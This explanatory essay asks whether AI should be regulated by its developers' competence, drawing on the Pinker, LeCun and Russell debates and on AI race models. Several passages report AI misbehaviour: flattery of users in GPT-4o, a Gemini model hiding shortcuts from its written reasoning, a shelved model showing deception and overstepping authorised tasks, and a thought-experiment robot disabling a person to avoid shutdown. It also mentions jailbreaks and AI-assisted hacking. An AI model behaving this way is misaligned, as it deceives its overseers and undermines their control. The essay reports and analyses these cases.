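# Should AI be governed by the competence of its developers, and how fast will the ability to build it spread?

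## What does it mean to govern AI by the competence of its builders?

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) by the competence of its builders means writing rules that depend mainly on who makes an AI system, and less on what the system is or what people do with it. The idea rests on the claim that the same technology is safe in skilled hands and dangerous in unskilled ones. Most countries already regulate surgery and commercial flying this way, by restricting who may do them rather than banning the tools. People who apply the claim to AI focus on the developer, the person or organisation that trains or substantially modifies an AI model, rather than on someone who only uses it.

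Engineers have long held something like this view. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the computer scientist Alan Bundy (2016) argued that the threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb rather than too smart, because programs have bugs and people expect them to know more than they do. If Bundy is right, the solution is good engineering, and good engineers are the people to trust. AI companies make a related argument about themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company's work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its argument is also based on developers' concern for safety, while Bundy's is based on their skill, and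 a developer can have one without the other.

### Competence, caution and intent

The phrase "skilled hands" covers three qualities. Competence is the skill to make an AI system do what its makers intend and to find out when it does not. Caution is the willingness to spend time and money on safety and to hold back a system that fails its tests. Intent is what a person wants the system for. Incompetence, carelessness or bad intent can each lead to harm on its own.

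Moltbook is a case of missing competence. It is a social network where AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, post messages to one another. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all of the code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* recounts how the security company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found an exposed key that let them read and change the whole database. The database held private messages, the email addresses of more than 6,000 people and more than a million credentials. There is no sign that the founder meant any harm, but the flaw was elementary, and anyone used to securing websites would have known to look for it.

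OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did not lack such skill when it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The update made the model flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic tests had looked good and the few users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched anyway, began withdrawing the update within days, and afterwards called the launch a mistake. This was mainly a lapse of caution, because the company overrode its testers' doubts. However, its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, which one could fairly call a gap in competence.

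The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) describes a case of deliberate misuse, in which hackers used Claude, with some help from ChatGPT, to break into nine Mexican government systems and steal 195 million identities, including tax records and birth details. Both models came from highly skilled companies and had safeguards against this sort of use. Skilled users can also do harm. Anthropic reported that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool to target about thirty companies and government agencies in September 2025, and got into a few of them. The claim about skilled hands therefore assumes that the skilled people mean well.

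Researchers who classify AI risks draw similar lines, mostly because the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts harms by who has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system does, and it knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. In mistakes, nobody does. A fourth group, structural risks, arises from many actors together, with no single one at fault. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs deliberate harm with measures such as identity checks on customers, and unintended harm with clearer accountability and the study of past failures. It also discusses "competency", but means the model's rather than the developer's. A model may do harm by failing at something people want or by succeeding at something they do not want, and a very competent developer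 could produce a model that does the latter.

Not every accident points to a fault in the builder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts harms as accidents when they occur even though the developers meant well and followed reasonable safety practices. It also criticizes much of the industry for a lack of caution, saying it has kept the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually just a nuisance.

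### Three proposals

People who accept the claim about competence can still want quite different rules. One proposal is to require individual programmers to pass examinations and hold a licence that a regulator can withdraw, as countries do with doctors and pilots. This would do more to ensure competence than caution, because programmers seldom decide when a product ships. In the GPT-4o case, some testers noticed that something was wrong, and licensing them would not have changed the company's decision.

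Another proposal is to regulate the organisation that develops the AI, by checking whether it tests its models, listens to its own testers and gives someone the authority to stop a release. These checks cover caution as well as skill. Starting with the organisation departs from the usual framing of the subject, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a central debate over frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given date, as whether rules should apply to the models or to their uses.

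The third proposal is to vet the user. Someone checks who is asking, and perhaps why, before giving them access to a dangerous capability, much as a bank checks a new customer's identity. The check is mainly for intent, though it might also cover training, as when a pharmacist supplies a restricted drug only to a doctor. Unlike the other two proposals, vetting requires someone to control the user's access to the model, and whether anyone does depends on how the developer released it.

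### How developers train a model and people run it

Present-day AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths, called weights, are set in training rather than written by hand. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a training program feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so that the errors shrink over billions or trillions of examples.

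Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns general patterns from an immense collection of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

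Deciding what to score takes a lot of skill. In OpenAI's early assessment, GPT-4o became too flattering because of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

Running a trained model, known as inference, is separate from training. The network computes an answer to a user's question without changing its weights. Compute is the computing work that training or inference takes. For training, people measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A developer does the huge computation for pre-training once, while each answer afterwards takes very little compute by comparison. The compute used for answers still adds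 up over millions of users, and it is higher for the newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Open-weight and closed models

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private, so everyone else can use the model only through the developer's service, such as a chat application or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

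Some researchers define the term more strictly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model works on), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses users' freedom to modify and fine-tune. Neither definition requires the developer to release the training data, which is one reason "open source" is usually the wrong name for these models. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have downloadable weights but come with a restrictive licence and no training code.

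The difference between closed and open-weight models matters a great deal for any rule about who may do what. The company behind a closed model can watch how people use it, shut an account, or repair a fault for everybody at once. OpenAI was able to return ChatGPT to the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours because the model ran on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights of the faulty version, copies would have stayed in circulation. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing weights is irreversible: hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Users of an open-weight model can also strip out its safeguards much more easily and run it where no one is watching. But open weights also let researchers inspect a model closely, and they let people without much money adapt it, for example to a language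 that large companies neglect.

### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is one that serves both useful and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is the usual example, because a company can repair a flaw in its product and a criminal can use the same flaw to break in. In biology, knowledge that helps a laboratory study a disease may help somebody else spread one.

An AI model's ability to find security flaws is hard to reconcile with the idea that competent builders make AI safe. A model that is very good at finding flaws is a success by its makers' own standard, and the harm depends on who is using it. The developer can train the model to refuse requests that look dangerous, but a security engineer and a thief may type the same request, and a model that refuses both is less useful to the engineer.

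### Who can build, modify or use a model

Four barriers limit who can do any of this. The most visible is money for compute. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, including data and specialised staff. The second barrier is skill, some of it tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. The third is data, which teams must collect, clean and filter in enormous quantities. The fourth is access to weights, for anyone who wants to start from an existing model.

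How high each barrier stands depends on whether a person wants to build a model, modify one or merely use one.

| | Money for compute | Skill | Data | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a leading model from scratch | Very high | A team of specialists | An immense, filtered collection | Not needed, since training creates them |
| Modifying an existing model | Usually far lower | Some technical knowledge | Often a small set of chosen examples | Needed, unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service |
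| Using a model as it is | Low | Often only ordinary language | None | Not needed for a closed model; a download for an open-weight one |

The middle row, downstream developers, is easy to overlook. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another party's model, either by fine-tuning it or by building software around it that extends what it can do. These developers range from individuals to large corporations, live all over the world and are growing in number. They can make a model more dangerous deliberately, for example by overriding its training to refuse questions about chemical weapons, or accidentally, by improving an ability for a legitimate purpose that also serves a harmful one. Even a skilled downstream developer may be unable to judge the result because the original developer has not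 shared enough about the model, and the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make.

Using a model can take very little skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who often gave his AI agents vague instructions and left most of the technical work to them. Researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions, found no confirmation that he made money from the break-ins. He was also careless enough to ask Claude for help with his CV, which contained his full name. He was clearly not someone who could train a frontier model, and an examination for AI programmers would not have applied to him.

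The four barriers can fall at different speeds. The compute needed for a given result gets gradually cheaper as chips and training methods improve. Skill spreads as people publish, change jobs and write tools that do part of the work. Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reduce a developer's need for data and original research. Access to weights, by contrast, can go from almost nobody to everybody in an afternoon if a developer publishes them. Someone who won't be able to build a particular model for many years may therefore be able to modify it much sooner, and can often use it on the day it comes out.

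## Would competent developers build safe AI?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, argues that anyone skilled enough to build a very powerful AI system would also have the sense to make it safe. He makes this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), an essay in the collection *Possible Minds*. He is arguing against the value-alignment problem, the worry that an AI system will pursue the goal people give it literally, at the expense of everything they forgot to mention. In the usual stories, a system in charge of the water level behind a dam floods a town, or a system told to make paper clips uses human bodies as raw material.

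Pinker calls these stories self-refuting. The people in them are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to hand it control without testing it. The machine is brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so dim that it causes havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. As a positive argument, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Only very good engineers could build a very powerful AI system.
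2. Good engineers test a machine before they give it control of anything important.
3. Testing would expose a system that pursued one goal and ignored the side effects.
4. A very intelligent system would not behave like that anyway, because weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence.

Pinker never spells out the claim that testing would expose the fault, but the argument needs it.

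Pinker cites the safety record of rich countries as evidence that engineers test what they build. Death rates in industry, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accidents and changed rules and designs. Since these improvements largely followed accidents and came partly from governments, they are weaker evidence that the builders of a new kind of machine will make it safe early on without being required to.

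Pinker's claim about intelligence conflicts with another argument in the same essay. He writes that the ability to choose well among conflicting goals "is intelligence", rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install. But he also argues that a clever machine need not want power, because goals are separate from intelligence. By the same reasoning, a clever machine need not want what its makers want. It could understand what they meant and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded.

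### LeCun on brakes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, made a similar argument in 2019, when he was running AI research at Facebook. He made it in a public exchange with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A reader preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

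Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that would disable the person first. The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct or a desire for power to do this, because staying switched on is useful for fetching coffee, as it is for almost any other goal.

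LeCun did not dispute that such a robot would be dangerous. He said that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to include a way to add new safeguards later. He compared it to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which no one would be stupid enough to build.

LeCun's argument is stronger than Pinker's in one respect, because it does not require engineers to get everything right before they release a system. He expected mistakes, like those that made early jetliners lose their wings, and relied on people to correct them. He also thought AI would be easier to correct than people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas societies have to shape people indirectly through education and law.

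Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, was less sure in the same exchange. He said that correcting mistakes had worked when each mistake was limited and local, but that more powerful systems make mistakes more damaging and leave less time to react. He also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release something dangerous. That question is about the least competent or least scrupulous developer, rather than the competent one in LeCun's argument, and it becomes more pressing as the number of developers grows.

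### What skilled people leave out

When someone in the exchange asked why people would build machines that do not share their values, Russell answered that they do so all the time. His main example was social media companies, which had set their systems to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had stopped on finding that clicks were the wrong objective, and by then it had already put that objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

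LeCun called the episode unremarkable because the company had noticed bad effects and acted against them. Each side seems to be right about a different part of it. Highly skilled people chose the wrong objective and used it on an enormous scale. They were able to change it, but only after it had been running for years, and the system could not resist them. The case is evidence that competent people can make such a mistake, and it gives some support to LeCun's claim that they can correct it.

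In a conversation with Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Russell explained more fully how skilled people go wrong. Pinker had said that real machines never have a single goal. His example was a car, whose designers want it to go fast but also fit a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference, because any list of goals amounts to a way of ranking possible futures, and what matters is whether the machine's ranking matches the one people would give.

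Russell thinks that designers will never quite manage to specify everything people care about. Suppose that people care about a hundred things and the designers write down ninety. The machine's objective then leaves out the other ten, so if it can gain even slightly on the ninety by sacrificing one of the ten, it will do so, and it will usually keep going until it reaches some physical limit. Russell's example of an omission is the colour of the sky. Nobody would list it as a human value, because no one is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

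More skill helps with this only up to a point. A better engineer will write a longer list and think of more side effects, but nobody can list things that have never occurred to anyone. The argument assumes a machine that searches very hard for the best way to satisfy a fixed objective. Pinker objected that nobody was building such a machine, and that engineers make tools to solve specific problems. Russell proposed building systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore act cautiously. He admitted that this approach has problems too, including that a system might change people's preferences instead of satisfying them.

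Russell also doubted that testing could do as much as Pinker hoped. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic problems and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. Trying to prove mathematically that the circuit was correct would have caught it. Testing a powerful AI system is much harder, because testers need to know what will happen when it acts in the world, and they cannot simulate the whole world.

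### Does asking for safeguards concede the point?

Pinker had answered this kind of criticism before Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. In a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on the blog Why Evolution Is True in January 2019, Pinker accused Russell of first imagining an outlandish technology without the obvious safeguards and then saying that it must have them. Pinker agreed that it must, said that this had been his point all along, and gave the example of his food processor, which has a safety guard.

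Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, that safeguards do not appear by themselves. A working culture of safety consists of people who point out how a design could fail and then find ways to prevent it. For example, someone has to point out that molten sodium from a reactor's pipes might meet the water on the turbine side before anyone will redesign the pipes. Pinker was therefore relying on the culture of safety while telling some of the people who practise it that they were wasting their time.

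When the two men talked in 2020, their views were closer than this suggests. Russell said that he did not find it particularly plausible that AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker agreed that engineers should look for ways a system could fail, and conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. But he still thought that stories about human extinction were a poor guide to ordinary engineering, and that they drew talented people away from problems such as climate change.

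Pinker's rejoinder works against the cruder stories, since it is reasonable to trust experts not to forget something as obvious as brakes. But it doesn't address faults that are hard to see, which are the ones experts are most likely to leave in. Russell's best evidence that such faults get through was the 2011 Fukushima accident. He said nobody could call the Japanese nuclear industry unsophisticated or unconcerned with safety, and it still failed. Pinker had said earlier in the conversation that vivid accidents stoke an irrational fear of nuclear power, and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. That argument concerns how much harm the failure did, and leaves open whether a competent and careful industry could have avoided it.

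### Why skill at programming is not enough

LeCun's comparison of AI to cars is less reassuring because a trained model is harder to inspect and correct. A car designer can explain what each part of the brakes does and calculate how quickly they will stop the car. A programmer can find the line that causes a fault in a conventional program and rewrite it. A trained model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on weights set during training.

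Even specialists did not foresee how well deep learning would work. Russell told Pinker that most people would not have expected that anyone could train a network with a thousand layers and some 20 million units, and that it had come as a big surprise. He thought it might take another decade to better understand why the method works.

Developers therefore learn what a model does mostly by trying it out. They give it tasks, read its answers and try to provoke bad behaviour before a customer does. Researchers can also study a network's inner workings, but they cannot yet use this to predict how the model will act in every situation. Competence thus requires at least two skills, training capable models and designing tests that reveal their faults, and a team may be excellent at the first but much worse at the second. Someone who has written reliable banking software for twenty years may have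 little practice at either.

It also means that engineers cannot change a model's objective as cleanly as LeCun suggested. They can change what training rewards, but the model may respond in a way they did not want.

### An accidental penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a mistake made in training. Models sometimes take shortcuts, getting a good score without doing the task properly. Google was penalising shortcuts during training, and in one run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

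The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer of them. The share that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. The likely explanation is that training makes penalised outputs less common, and a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have seen a great improvement, but Google could also identify shortcuts that the model had not mentioned. Google is one of the most experienced AI developers in the world, yet a small mistake in its training set-up put the penalty in the wrong place and taught the model to hide the behaviour that the penalty was meant to prevent. This clearly illustrates Russell's claim that skilled engineers can state the wrong objective. A less skilled team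 might have made the same mistake and reported it as a success, whereas Google found the error, measured its effect and published the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### OpenAI holds back a model

A decision at OpenAI also supports Pinker's argument. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that it dropped the plan after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, confirmed the reason. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

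This is close to what Pinker said competent people would do. The developers built a powerful system, tested it, found that it behaved badly and did not release it. This also compares well with OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in 2025, when the company overrode its testers' doubts. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The support is only partial. OpenAI's skill at building models did not stop it from producing one that was more deceptive. Its skill at detecting the problem and its willingness to give up a planned release protected the public, but that willingness is caution rather than competence. A company under more pressure from its rivals might have gone ahead with the release. Tests also catch only the faults that someone thought to look for, and in 2025 OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery.

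The reported faults also fit badly with Pinker's claim about intelligence. Deceiving people is not an elementary misunderstanding, because it usually requires some idea of what they believe. More intelligence could therefore make this fault worse.

### Do developers differ?

Developers of capable models clearly differ in how often their models refuse dangerous requests. One might expect them to be more alike if competence were the main thing that made AI safe. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compared refusal rates for models including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic.

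The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking tests on that model.

The difference is stark, but refusals are a narrow measure of safety. They mainly concern misuse, whereas Pinker, LeCun and Russell were arguing about machines that pursue the wrong goals. A model could also get a perfect score by refusing every question about security, including harmless ones. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. It also tests whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

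Lack of skill is not a very convincing explanation for the difference. Z.ai is plainly good at building models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026), judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026), the released version of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. The tests differed from SaferAI's, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Z.ai could train a model to refuse when it chose to.

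Making refusals hold up against a determined user is harder, and the developer's skill may matter more. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. American companies have trouble with this too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

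Priorities seem to explain more of the difference. Z.ai published no safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer will test for and how it will respond, for GLM-5.2. It was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Two months or so between models is too little time to acquire a whole new set of skills, so it seems more likely that the company had begun to take the danger more seriously. Releasing the weights also gives developers less reason to work on safeguards, since users can remove them when they run a model on their own computers.

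The law gives developers different reasons to care about safety, though it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, told reporters that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of biology or hacking. A Chinese company therefore has a strong legal reason to control what its model says about politics and a weaker one to make it refuse to help a hacker. The White House has a framework for reviewing some closed models for hacking risks, though The Next Web notes that it reportedly does not cover open models. The framework is voluntary, so it cannot have compelled Anthropic to make Claude refuse so much.

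Anthropic's strictness about refusals has not persuaded everyone that the company is safe. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. These criticisms concern Anthropic's caution and have little to do with its engineers' competence.

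Pinker signed the statement, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The statement is about one company's conduct, so his signature doesn't show that he has changed his mind about whether competent people build safe AI. The other signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so signing it is weak evidence of anyone's wider views on the risk.

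## Is AI safer when fewer groups can build it?

If skilled developers can still build dangerous AI, having fewer developers may be safer in some ways. Rivals who race one another may neglect safety, and each additional developer could make a serious mistake or intend harm. But having fewer developers also gives each one more power, which is itself a danger.

### A race in which safety costs speed

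*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early mathematical model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

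A team gains more by neglecting safety when μ is low, because it can then easily overtake its rivals. When μ is high, the teams differ so much in capability that neglecting safety rarely changes who wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the teams don't care which of them succeeds, and when e = 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

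Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

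In the next case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It wins if every other team is less capable, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Weighing the benefit of more safety against the lower chance of winning, as before, gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which a team's safety rises with its capability. The solution is s = x/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. More capable teams therefore take more precautions, because they can do so and still be more likely to win.

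Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety Δ below the leader's safety, s, for an expected value of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety only to that level.

Safety can't exceed 1, which is why each formula for the risk of disaster has two cases:

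| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en), at most 1 | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/k, at most 1 | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k; otherwise k^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, at most 1 | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks:

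| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Adding teams makes the results worse in every column. Without information, the risk is zero with two teams, 0.33 with three and 0.50 with four. The zero is fragile because a team that cut its safety slightly at that point would gain exactly as much as it lost. With public information, adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, which leaves the leader less room for precautions.

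In the formula for teams that know nothing, the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e) appear only multiplied together, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. For five teams, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 0.60 to 0.20. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams.

### When more teams make the race safer

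Adding teams does not always increase the risk. For example, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5% when μ is 6, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability.

This happens because only weak teams take risks under those conditions. Each team is more willing to take risks when there are five, since it takes full precautions only if its capability is at least 3, compared with 1.5 when there are two. But a risk-taker can win only if all the other teams are weak too. The chance that both of two teams fall below 1.5 is 1 in 16, while the chance that all five fall below 3 is 1 in 32. The winner among five teams is also usually closer to the threshold for full precautions than the winner between two.

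The exception depends on each team knowing only its own capabilities. If the same teams also know one another's, going from two to five raises the risk from about 8% to 19%. AI companies are probably closer to this second case, because they publish test results and can try out one another's products.

### What "capability" leaves out

The model gives little support for leaving AI to the most capable teams, because capability here means skill at finishing first. Safety in the model is closer to caution than to competence, since a team chooses it by giving up speed. All the teams are equally good at finding faults, and none wrongly believes that its system is safe. A government that licensed only the fastest developers might end up with five that were almost level, which is when the leader has the least room for precautions.

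Skill at safety could still make a large difference by reducing how much precautions slow teams down. If every team lost half as much speed for the same level of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. For five hostile teams without information, the risk would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. This supports spreading knowledge about safety to all developers, including the ones a regulator trusts least.

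### Is it harmful to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk in their model. Teams are safest when they know nothing, and public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, though it can be safer when both μ and enmity are low. If this held in practice, rules requiring companies to disclose what their models can do might be dangerous.

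Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a different conclusion by varying how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race, a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, while in a less decisive one, a team slightly behind still has a good chance. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, but teams that learn they are close may drastically reduce safety to win.

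The researchers found that the second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper on the same model, applies this finding to the 2013 result. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In less decisive races, everyone is safer when information is public than when it is private.

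Emery-Xu and colleagues also allowed the loser to affect safety. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence grows relative to the winner's, whatever the teams know. They attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others bear part of the consequences.

### Does the winner take all?

The 2013 model also assumes that there is one finish line and crossing it first matters enormously. The worked example above goes further by setting e at 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, notes that companies may prefer a rival's success to a disaster. Being first might not be much of an advantage, or a disaster might wreck the economy they all depend on. Either would lower e and therefore the risk.

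*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the advantage of winning from nothing to everything. Losing control of a superintelligent system would harm the country that built it as well as its rival. If that harm is bad enough to outweigh the benefit of winning, a selfish government may prefer to pause.

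Some people expect AI to start improving itself so quickly that a small lead becomes overwhelming. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether even such rapid self-improvement would let one country dominate the others, since rivals could steal the leader's model weights or threaten to attack. It admits these considerations are not conclusive.

Several companies now sell leading AI systems, which suggests that the race has not been winner-take-all so far. The winner-take-all model is still relevant because developers decide how much to spend on safety according to what they believe about the race. A company that wrongly believes second place is worthless will cut safety spending as much as one that is right.

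### When any one of many actors can do harm

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. This suits the question of who builds the first system of some kind, but not what happens when the hundredth group can build one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Presumably few of these programmes could have won a race, but any of them might eventually build something dangerous.

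The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of independent actors who could cause one. If each of N such actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.1% with a thousand actors and about 63% with a million.

To bring the risk from a million actors back down to 0.1%, each would have to be a thousand times safer. Training and examinations might make developers ten times safer, but a thousandfold improvement is hard to imagine. Rules based on competence therefore work best while few actors can build AI, and their number grows as AI becomes cheaper to build.

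The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and p would change as N grows. Vetting could keep out some of the people most likely to do harm. By the time later developers gain an ability, others may have learned to defend against it. But the first organisations to build something are often large and have a reputation to lose, and those who come later may have less to lose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, half-jokingly described the same trend as a "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The name refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

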